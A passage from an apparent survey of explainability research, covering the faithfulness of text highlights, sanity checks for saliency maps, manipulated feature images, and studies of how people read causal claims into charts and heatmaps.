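Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to the way people explain behaviour. Following Miller's survey, they distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the chain of events behind an action, from social attribution, which ascribes an intention or a human-like procedure to whoever acted. "She drank the water because she was thirsty" makes both kinds of attribution. People ascribe intentions even to objects that have none, as participants did with moving geometric shapes, to which they also ascribed emotions, in a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel.

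A highlight invites social attribution because people highlight texts too. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that readers are likely to take a highlight either as a summary, made before a decision and containing everything needed to reach it, or as evidence, selected afterwards to support the decision. Select-predict models guarantee neither. If the selector has already determined the decision, the highlight is not a neutral summary. Nor can it be evidence selected to support the predictor's decision, because the predictor decides only after the highlight is selected. A selector with no access to the task might produce a true summary, but Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model with such a selector.

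They propose aligned faithfulness as the standard. An explanation meets it if it accurately describes the causal chain behind the output and the model also behaves as readers take the explanation to imply. In the model that marks one word or two, the highlight is faithful because the predictor received nothing else, but misaligned because readers wrongly infer that the predictor used what the words mean.

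Readers can also misunderstand a diagram because of its labels. Neural module networks answer questions by assembling small networks into a graph, each named for its job. The graph shows the exact order of computation, but Subramanian and colleagues (2020) called such graphs unfaithful when a component did not do what its name suggested. On Jacovi and Goldberg's account, the graph shows the causal chain correctly, but the names mislead readers about what each step does.

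*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) extends the argument to scores based on erasure. Readers expect such a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Hase and colleagues imagine a network that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To score a word, a program replaces it with a blank and records how the output changes. But the training data contained no blanks, so the network's response to one depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. The score correctly measures the effect of the replacement, but part of that effect has nothing to do with what the network learned. They propose adding copies of the training texts with most of the words blanked out to the training data. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six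 datasets.

### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest changing the order of the steps so that a highlight really is what one group of readers takes it to be, namely evidence for a decision:

1. The predictor reads the full text and produces an output.
2. The selector marks words that might support that output.
3. The predictor runs again on the marked words alone, and the highlight is acceptable only if the output is the same.

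The selector can no longer covertly make the decision, because the predictor has already made it. The design also avoids the loss of accuracy seen in the three select-predict methods, which made 13% to 22% more errors on IMDb film reviews than comparable models given the full text.

The third step guarantees that the marked words are enough to produce the output by themselves. It does not show that they caused the output when the predictor had the full text, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that a highlight includes all the evidence. If the toy classifier is the predictor, "disappointed" passes, because that word alone is enough for a negative verdict. A selector that imitates human highlights could therefore still show "disappointed" and leave out "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg say that the new design makes dominant selectors impossible. This is true in that the selector cannot determine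 the verdict, but it can still leave out the reason for it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also propose a contrastive procedure that does better in this case, based on the observation that people usually want to know why a model gave one output rather than another. To explain why the verdict was negative rather than positive, a program first finds the longest highlight that the classifier would label positive. This is the whole review except "Iran", with a total of +0.5. The program then finds the smallest addition that makes the verdict negative again, which is "Iran". They tried the procedure on a news story about a fault in Siemens phones, which a model had wrongly filed under science and technology instead of business. The model would have classified the story correctly without its headline. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to bring back the mistake.

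Zheng and colleagues object that the third step gives the predictor unfamiliar text full of blanks. Jacovi and Goldberg had taken some precautions, using a network that had learned to fill in missing words and training it further on randomly highlighted texts. Zheng and colleagues would rather keep selection before prediction, with a selector that people can understand and that collects evidence for every class. Readers would learn more from such a model than from evidence chosen after the decision, but Zheng and colleagues' user study suggests the selectors they tested were far from understandable.

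### Whether alignment lets plausibility back in

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls social attribution a "double-edged sword" because it can promote plausibility without regard to faithfulness. Requiring a model to behave as readers expect may seem to make human approval a test of explanations again. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the failures come from readers misunderstanding the model's process, whether or not they find the highlight convincing.

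Alignment and plausibility do not always go together. If a highlight on "Iran" has passed verification and readers take it as evidence for the negative verdict, it is aligned, even though it looks like a terrible reason. The dominant selector's highlight on "disappointed" looks like a good reason but is misaligned. Training the selector to imitate human highlights produced this mismatch. Jacovi and Goldberg reject such training as a remedy and consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

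To evaluate alignment, researchers have to ask readers what causal claim they think a highlight makes, rather than whether it convinces them. They then test the model to see whether that claim is true. Jacovi and Goldberg drew up their list of likely readings without surveying readers, so the choice between "summary" and "evidence" still needed checking.

### What readers fill in

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) ask what information people need to make sense of behaviour. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Dirt on the camera made the software mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h one, and at that speed an unseen bump threw the car off the road. A full account includes what the software represented (a limit of 50 km/h), what caused it to do so (the sign, the camera and the dirt), and any outside cause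 that affected only the result (the bump). It also needs a contrast, such as the same drive with a clean camera. If an explanation leaves one of these out, readers may guess it from how they would have behaved themselves.

Highlights usually leave gaps that readers must fill in themselves. Suppose a classifier labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and the highlight marks "Mexican". One reader may think the classifier responds to the country and wonder what it would do with "Indian". Another may think it responds to the type of food and wonder about "fish". Both interpretations fit the highlight, so either reader could be wrong about the next review even if the highlight is faithful. Jacovi and colleagues recommend supplying the missing information and letting readers try out changed inputs. Their analysis relies on imagined readers, so it identifies possible misunderstandings but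 doesn't measure how common they are.

The 2022 paper is also less strict about faithfulness, which it describes as "useful but not necessary" for a successful explanation. In this view, an explanation succeeds if it gives readers a coherent picture of the model that further observations do not contradict. This is a considerable change from aligned faithfulness. The toy classifier's weighted sum and the three ordered rules from the previous section give the same verdict on every review. Someone who believes that the program adds up weights, when it follows the rules, will never see a verdict that contradicts this belief. The belief may be good enough for predicting verdicts, but an engineer who tried to lower the weight on "Iran" would find no weights to change.

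## Images that look right whatever the model does

A heatmap of a photograph often looks as people expect. In a picture of a bird, it traces the bird. But a program can produce such a heatmap without using much of what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by destroying what the model had learned and drawing the heatmap again.

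### Randomising the weights

Everything a network learns in training is in its weights. If a heatmap explains something the network has learned, it should change when the weights are replaced by random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues replaced them in stages:

1. Draw a heatmap for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Put random numbers in place of the weights in the top block of layers, the one nearest the output, and draw the heatmap again.
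3. Do the same to the next block down, leaving the blocks above it random, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

This took 17 rounds for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. One of their measures was Spearman's rank correlation. Like Kendall's τ, it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The simplest method tested colours each pixel by its gradient, which is how the output responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Its heatmaps changed substantially when the network was randomised, and so did those of Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer and produces coarse blobs. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its heatmaps stayed the same however much of the network was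 random, and so did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the scores from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, and the other, integrated gradients, averages gradients over a series of darker copies of the photograph before multiplying. In a picture of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the output, were scrambled, and the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone looking only at the pixels' brightness would have missed this.

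In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Guided backpropagation's heatmap for a handwritten zero changed, but it still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. Adebayo and colleagues compare shuffling the labels to assigning random diagnoses to CT scans. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are randomised, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

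### Where the outline comes from

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no model or training, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. They traced the resemblance partly to the structure of image networks, many of which slide small filters across the picture. Even a single filter with arbitrary weights can pick out an edge.

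Suppose a network has one filter, with weights −2, 1 and 2. At each pixel in a row, the filter multiplies the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour by these weights, in that order, and adds the results. The network sets negative sums to zero and outputs the total of the rest. The row below goes from bright (5) to dark (1), and the value at each end continues beyond what is shown.

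| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter's sum | 5 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Each pixel contributes to three sums, and its gradient is the total of its weights in the sums that are positive. In the flat areas, bright or dark, all three are positive, so the gradient is −2 + 1 + 2 = 1. Near the edge, some of the sums are negative and drop out, so the gradient differs. A heatmap of these gradients would therefore show the edge, even though the network has learned nothing. This filter's gradients would not show an edge from dark to bright, but those of its mirror image would, and real networks have many filters.

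Multiplying the gradient by the input brings the picture into the heatmap more directly. A black pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient is, and a white digit on a black background stands out even if the gradients are random. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the heatmap and makes the results similar whatever the model's weights are. They also found that the conclusions about images did not transfer directly to text.

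Most people would expect to find the evidence for an object's label at its edges. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since a viewer who recognises a bird in a heatmap may take this as a sign that the network relied on the bird.

### Objections to the check

Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the test if one keeps the signs when comparing the scores. This agrees with what Adebayo and colleagues measured, but it only helps users whose heatmaps show the signs.

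Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made the more basic objection that an accurate method can fail the check. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network has nothing else to respond to. A trained network also responds to the digit, because the digit determines the label. A method that tracked both networks correctly would therefore produce two similar heatmaps and fail. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

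They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use a different part of the picture from a random network. In one task, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the correct label was always the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network, but both halves of the image for a random one. Guided backpropagation, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test, therefore passed this one, as did the plain gradient.

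This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. It does not help someone who has an ordinary photograph of a single object, where the heatmap would look much the same whatever the network had learned. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a method that ignores it, but they worry that the check, done carefully, may be too easy to pass to help much in choosing between methods.

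Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the check can also reward bad heatmaps. One of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used is the structural similarity index, which compares matching patches of two pictures A and B:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)].

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If one picture is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the second factor is small. A program that ignored the model and returned fresh noise every time would therefore do extremely well. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why the gradient method did so well.

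Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after the randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When they randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 possible labels still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should change very little too.

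They also compared the randomisation check with an erasure test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation check. This is evidence that its heatmaps mark regions that matter to the output. But networks trained on photographs of single objects usually depend on the object, so a method that marked the object for an unrelated reason could also do well.

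Binder and colleagues conclude that the check should show only whether the weights affect the heatmap, and should not rank the methods that pass. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposed two revised versions of the check. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise, and the other does not use a similarity measure to compare heatmaps.

### Results on newer networks

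*Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the check on 565 photographs and three networks, including ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and process them with attention, much as language models process words. The table compares heatmaps from two of the trained networks with those from copies with random weights in most layers. The copy of ViT-B/16 kept some trained weights, including part of those in its attention components. "Order" is the rank correlation of the scores' absolute values, and "edges" measures how well the outlines in the two heatmaps agree.

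| Method | VGG-16: order | VGG-16: edges | ViT-B/16: order | ViT-B/16: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

LIME, the method that fits a simple stand-in model, first divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, whose borders tend to follow the outlines of things in the picture. Those borders are the same for a trained network and a random one, so the heatmap keeps its outlines even though the importance of the patches changes a good deal. On the third network, ResNet-50, the random copy's output did not depend on the patches at all, and LIME's heatmap was uniform. *Playing the network backward* also notes that a method can be sensitive to the weights without being faithful.

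Some methods still fail outright. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that SplitLRP's heatmaps hardly changed after randomisation, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a classifier of crop diseases on 40 images. It included SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad's heatmaps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals after the final classifier and the last block of layers had been randomised. The correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were randomised too. SmoothGrad had also been better at pointing to the diseased spots, but if much of the heatmap comes from the structure of the image, it could point to them whether or not the classifier had used them.

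The result for one model does not carry over to another. The gradient method passed in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, but in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), only Grad-CAM's heatmaps degraded significantly after randomisation. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer for medical images with a built-in heatmap, which seemed unchanged after randomisation because its cosine similarity to the original was 0.96. But the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values.

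A heatmap that looks suspicious may still be sound. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method whose heatmaps can look like an edge detector's output, yet on 100 ImageNet photographs it selected different regions for the trained network and for a fully random one. The attention maps in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) also broke down when the weights were randomised. These experiments show that nobody can tell whether a heatmap is faithful by looking at it, so each combination of method and model needs its own test. They do not show that heatmaps in general are unfaithful. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, as it was for the probes compared with random copies of a language model.

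Some researchers rely on erasure tests for models that process images and text together. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tested heatmaps for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures, by removing the 5%, 15% or 30% of pixels with the highest scores and measuring how much less likely the model's original answer became. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), the central question for such models is now whether a small set of marked evidence survives tests of the model's behaviour, rather than whether one can draw a heatmap. This is a better question, although a picture missing 30% of its pixels is as unnatural as a sentence with missing words.

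### What viewers learn from a heatmap

A heatmap that does depend on the model may still not show people what they want to know. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, using photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each captioned with a word at the bottom. In one training set the caption always matched the picture, and in others it was wrong with a set probability. A network trained on these images could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy. If it stayed high, the network had been relying on the picture.

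They then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person did six tasks about one network, covering the three classes and two heatmap methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, participants saw four images with their heatmaps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were.

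From the heatmaps, people correctly judged whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With about 300 answers, a difference of two points could easily be chance. People were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture, but people who saw heatmaps of the network trained on correct captions thought the caption mattered more. Whenever one heatmap method led people to the right answer, the other did not, so a user with only one of them would have had no warning that it was misleading.

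The study does not establish that the heatmaps were unfaithful. They score every pixel, but the question was about two whole regions of different sizes. A faithful heatmap could have a few bright pixels on the caption and many fainter ones on the cab, and the viewer would have to add them up by eye. Kim and colleagues also presented a rival method, TCAV, which gives a single number for how often a concept such as "striped" pushes the output towards a class. Its scores closely matched the caption-free tests, but the 50 participants rated only heatmaps, so the experiment did not compare how well people understand the two methods.

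### Stories about game-playing agents

Heatmaps of a program playing a video game can be watched as a film, and viewers may be tempted to describe what the program is "looking at" and why. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen collected 46 such claims from 11 papers that had used heatmaps to explain agents, which are programs trained by trial and error to play games or carry out other tasks. Very few of the claims had been tested by experiment.

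One of their own tests used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to open a tunnel at one side and send the ball through it, so that it bounces behind the wall and destroys many bricks. Heatmaps of a trained agent highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels.

If the agent had learned about tunnels, the bright area should follow the tunnel wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this in a modifiable version of the game by mirroring the wall, which put the tunnel on the other side. The bright area did not reliably move with it. The heatmap seemed to respond at least partly to the place where tunnels had usually appeared during play, rather than to the tunnel itself. They concluded that heatmaps of agents are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but that only experiments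 like this one can support them. Their results concern particular agents and games, and another agent might have learned about tunnels.

### Feature images that show something else

A feature image is meant to show what a unit in a network responds to. A program makes the image by starting from noise and changing it to raise the unit's activation. *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) showed that someone can alter a network so that this procedure produces almost any picture they choose, while the network responds to ordinary photographs as before.

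Their method works because images under construction by such a program do not look like photographs. They added a small circuit that distinguishes the two. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the unit's usual activation. When it is an artificial image, a different part of the circuit takes over and responds most strongly to a picture the researchers have chosen, so the program adjusts its image towards that picture. An inspector who relied on feature images would learn nothing about how the unit responds to real photographs.

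This required deliberate tampering, so it matters most when a model's owner has something to hide. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks nobody had tampered with process feature images very differently from photographs, so a feature image is weaker evidence of what a unit does in normal use. They proved that feature images can be guaranteed reliable only for a very limited class of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. A particular feature image may still be informative.

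In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how informative feature images are to people. They showed participants two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and asked which patch would change a unit's activation more. This is a causal question, and the researchers could check the answer by running the network. Participants were right about 60% of the time without help and 67% of the time with feature images. Those who instead saw ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit did just as well, at 66% to 67%.

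## How readers see causes in pictures

Zimmermann and colleagues asked their participants which patch would change a unit's activation more. Most people who look at a picture draw their own conclusions about causes without being asked such a question, and details of the picture that add no evidence can influence those conclusions. Researchers have studied this most carefully with ordinary charts, because they can make up the data and so know which conclusions it supports.

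### One correlation in four formats

Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019), in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, generated 100 pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.6. They showed these data as a bar chart, a line chart, a scatter plot (one dot for each pair) or a short text. Only the labels differed between the four topics, which related smoking to lung cancer, breakfasts to school grades, spending on sports tickets to fitness, and Internet Explorer use to murder rates. Each of the 136 participants recruited online saw all four topics and all four formats, in varying combinations.

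Participants first wrote down what they concluded, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with two statements. For the data on breakfast and grades, the first statement was that students who eat breakfast more often tend to have higher grades, which the data support. The second was that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often. The researchers had described the data as coming from a survey, which cannot establish this causal claim. Well-organised students might both get up in time for breakfast and do their homework.

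| Format | Average agreement with the causal statement | Drew a causal conclusion in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 77 | 34% |
| Text | 71 | 39% |
| Line chart | 68 | 18% |
| Scatter plot | 67 | 21% |

People agreed fairly strongly with the causal statement in every format. The format had a small effect on their agreement (effect size 0.026), and the topic had a much larger one (0.274). Agreement with the statement about correlation hardly depended on the format, so the bar chart seems to have made people more willing to believe in a cause without convincing them that the correlation was stronger.

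Some participants who seemed to know the slogan "correlation is not causation" still assumed that a chart was meant to show causation, and rejected the correlation along with the causal claim. One said that the data on spending and fitness made no sense because there was no correlation between the two.

### Chart type and aggregation

The bar chart and the text, which both got high ratings, divided the students into those who ate breakfast more than four times a week and those who ate it less often, and gave only the average grade of each group. The scatter plot showed every pair of numbers. People could therefore have been responding either to the bars or to the averaging.

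In a second experiment, Xiong and colleagues separated the two by replacing the topics with meaningless labels such as "B" and "G". They averaged the data over 2, 8 or 16 groups and drew the averages as dots, lines or bars. Each of the 129 participants saw three of the charts. The table gives their average agreement with the causal statement.

| Marks | 2 groups | 8 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
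| Dots | 87 | 75 | 76 |
| Lines | 94 | 85 | 54 |
| Bars | 73 | 89 | 61 |
| All three | 85 | 83 | 64 |

Aggregation had a large effect on ratings, and the type of mark had a small effect. Bars now received the lowest ratings on average, although they had received the highest in the first experiment. Ratings did not always rise with more aggregation. Bars were rated highest with eight groups, and the differences between the three dot charts were not statistically significant.

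A third experiment, planned for 62 people, used data that had not been averaged. Participants saw the two values for each of 16 individuals in a pair of aligned charts. Their causal ratings averaged 55 for dots, 52 for lines and 43 for bars. Xiong and colleagues compare the overall average of 50 with 77 for aggregated data, but 77 appears to be the average for all the charts in the second experiment. A fairer comparison is with the ratings for the charts of 16 groups, which averaged 64. The gap is still 14 points, although the participants were different and the paired charts were unfamiliar.

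Averaging makes a relationship look tighter than it is among individuals. If two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of 0.6 among 100 people, the expected correlation between group averages is about 0.88 with 16 equal groups and about 0.93 with eight. With two groups, the chart has only two points, which a straight line always fits perfectly. In a two-group chart of breakfast and grades, a viewer cannot see the many students who skip breakfast and get good grades.

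This may explain much of the result, because aggregation also raised agreement with the correlational statement, from 70 with 16 groups to 92 with two. In the second and third experiments, people may have seen a stronger relationship and rated both statements accordingly. The first experiment is better evidence of a specifically causal effect, since only its causal ratings varied with the format. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a chart with two bars reminds people of a controlled experiment, with a treated group and an untreated one. Two participants did mention experiments when they saw the bar chart, but the study did not test this explanation.

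### Beliefs that come before the chart

The large effect of topic suggests that much of the causal claim people see in a chart comes from what they already believe. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, measured these beliefs before showing anyone a chart. They asked 92 people about 56 pairs of things, rating how much an increase in one would cause an increase in the other from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). For ice cream sales and shark attacks, 86 of the 92 answered 1. For alcohol consumption and the severity of liver disorders, 85 answered 4 or 5.

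A separate group of 229 people answered the same questions while looking at charts of invented data. The relationship in each chart had one of five strengths, from 0 for none to 1 for the strongest. For line charts, the fitted equation was

rating = 0.91 + 0.56·b + 1.74·s − 0.14·b·s,

where *b* is the first group's average belief about the pair and *s* is the strength of the relationship in the chart. Suppose people think there is no causal connection, so *b* is 1, and the chart shows the strongest relationship. The predicted rating is 3.07. If *b* is 4.5, about the highest in the study, and the line is flat, the predicted rating is 3.43. By this equation, people who see no relationship between two things they already connect will give a higher causal rating than people who see a strong relationship between two things they don't.

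The full model accounted for only 17% of the variation in individual answers. The study also does not allow a fair comparison of chart types, because each pair appeared in only one type, chosen to suit its data.

Beliefs can also affect which pattern people notice. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualization or Rationalization*, used scatter plots in which a trend and a set of clusters were about equally visible. They had shown 30 candidate plots to ten people and kept nine on which people split evenly between the trend and the clusters. They then labelled the same dots in different ways, for example as engine power and car price, which most people consider cause and effect, or as savings and credit risk, where few people expect more of one to cause more of the other.

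Sixty people described the plots online. When the labels included a pair that people already believed to be causal, 89% of the main observations were about the trend, and 34% of the responses used explicitly causal language. When the labels included only weakly connected pairs, 31% of the main observations were about the trend, and at most 5 of 180 responses used causal language. Interviews with ten more people suggested how readers arrive at such descriptions. When the pattern fitted their beliefs, they tended to accept it and add details from their own knowledge, for example that the most expensive dots might be racing cars. When it did not fit, they looked for reasons to discount it, such as missing data or an unusual group of patients. One participant wrote "Don't trust it" on a plot in which grades rose with coffee consumption.

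Readers' beliefs about cause even outweighed the placement of variables on the axes. In the first experiment by Xiong and colleagues, participants who drew causal conclusions always treated the variable on the horizontal axis as the cause. But when Wang and colleagues put blood pressure on the horizontal axis and alcohol consumption on the vertical one, people still described alcohol as the cause. Wang and colleagues tested this with only three plots of one pair of variables, and they call their findings as a whole preliminary.

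### A benchmark for causal judgements

It is hard to measure how much people overestimate causes without a correct answer for comparison. Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021) calculated one in *Causal Support*. Participants saw how many people in a sample had a disease, grouped by whether they had received a treatment and whether they carried a gene that causes the disease. They then split 100 votes between the explanation that the treatment protects against the disease and the explanation that it has no effect.

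Causal support, a measure that Kale and colleagues took from mathematical psychology, is the logarithm of the odds that an ideal judge would give the first explanation:

log [P(data | it works) / P(data | it has no effect)] + log [P(it works) / P(it has no effect)].

The second term is zero for a judge who starts undecided. If the data are three times as probable when the treatment works as when it doesn't, this judge should give 75 votes to the explanation that it works. If a second batch of patients favours that explanation by the same factor, the odds rise to nine to one and it should get 90 votes.

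Kale and colleagues analysed the answers of 408 people, who each used a text table, icons for individual patients, or one of three kinds of bar chart, two of them interactive. In every condition, people changed their votes much less than the evidence warranted, and they tended to give large samples too little weight. No chart was reliably better than the table. People who had linked bar charts but never clicked to filter the data were almost completely insensitive to the evidence, because the relevant comparison appeared only after a click. The main findings held in a second experiment, in which people had to detect confounding.

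When the evidence was evenly balanced, people who used the table, the icons or two of the three kinds of bar chart gave the treatment fewer than half of their votes. The shortfall was as large as 20 votes with the icons. If charts always made people too ready to see causes, we would expect the opposite. Unlike in the earlier studies, participants had the non-causal explanation in front of them, which may have made them take it more seriously, but Kale and colleagues say they can only speculate about the reason. They excluded 26% of recruits for failing an attention check, after finding their planned rule would have excluded 48%.

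### From charts to heatmaps

None of these experiments involved an explanation of a model, so their results may not apply to such explanations. Aggregation, for example, is irrelevant to a heatmap of a single photograph, which does not average over cases. It may matter for a bar chart of each feature's average importance to a model, because the chart hides how much that importance varies from case to case.

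The findings about prior belief are more relevant, although those beliefs play a different role with heatmaps. Someone who sees a chart showing no link between alcohol and liver disease can reasonably still think that alcohol damages the liver, because there is plenty of other evidence and one dataset should not outweigh it. A heatmap is meant to describe the model rather than the world, so the beliefs about the world that help people judge a chart can mislead them.

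If people treat heatmaps as they treated the scatter plots, they will take colour on a husky's ears as confirmation that the classifier works properly, and may add a reason of their own. They may dismiss colour on the snow behind the dog as a fault in the heatmap or a quirk of the photograph. Either way, they would keep their original belief. The chart studies did not test this prediction, but experiments on text heatmaps provide some direct evidence.

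### Long words and strong words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, examined whether people who see a heatmap of a sentence perceive the scores it displays. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words coloured in shades of red, and asked how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores behind the colours were random, so the researchers could combine every kind of word with every shade and estimate what influenced the 7,500 ratings besides the colour.

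The shade had by far the largest effect, so people did understand roughly what the heatmap was for. But other properties also mattered:

- Longer words received higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which the effect reversed. A longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning received higher ratings than neutral ones in the same shade.
- Words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
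- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment, as people got used to the range of colours.

The second effect is the one the chart studies would lead us to expect. Participants seem to have based their ratings partly on which words they would use to classify the review themselves. One rated a red full stop only 3, commenting that it was unclear why a full stop would be important even though the AI had coloured it red.

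In the review of the film about Iran, both effects could lead readers to misread a faithful heatmap. The toy classifier gives "Iran" four times the weight of "disappointed", but "disappointed" has three times as many letters. If colour strength is proportional to weight and all letters are equally wide, "Iran" has only a third more total colour than "disappointed". Readers don't add up colour this exactly, and the effect of length levels off, but they also tend to see a negative word like "disappointed" as more important than the name of a country.

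Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and scores calculated by integrated gradients for a real model. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but an effect of a word's positive or negative meaning appeared only in the first. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the word-length effect using longer texts from Wikipedia, with both random scores and scores from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input.

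Some of these distortions can be reduced. When Schuff and colleagues displayed the scores as bars instead of coloured backgrounds, the effect of word length disappeared. They also reduced the drift in ratings over time by adjusting the colours to offset the over- and underestimates that their statistical model predicted. Neither method changes what a reader considers a good reason. Xiong and colleagues used bars for a different purpose, to have people judge the relationship between two quantities, so the two results don't conflict.

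### Data scientists and scrambled explanations

Crowd workers may know little about machine learning. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, who use explanations to find faults in data and models. The researchers planted several faults in 1994 US census data, then trained models on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as software might when filling in missing values.

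Eleven data scientists explored a model using either SHAP or a tool that displays a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, much as the toy classifier does for words. The questions covered six common problems. Participants noticed only 2.5 of them on average, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Four noticed the problem with ages. Another saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

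Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The two groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable, but people who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was. On average, they seem to have assumed that the charts were accurate and the model was bad.

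Their doubts had little practical effect. Few people in either group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and the two groups rated the model's readiness for use similarly. Overall, only 18% rated its readiness as low. One person who had seen a scrambled chart said it made "actual sense" that education, full-time work and marriage pointed to a high income. More experienced data scientists were somewhat less prone to this.

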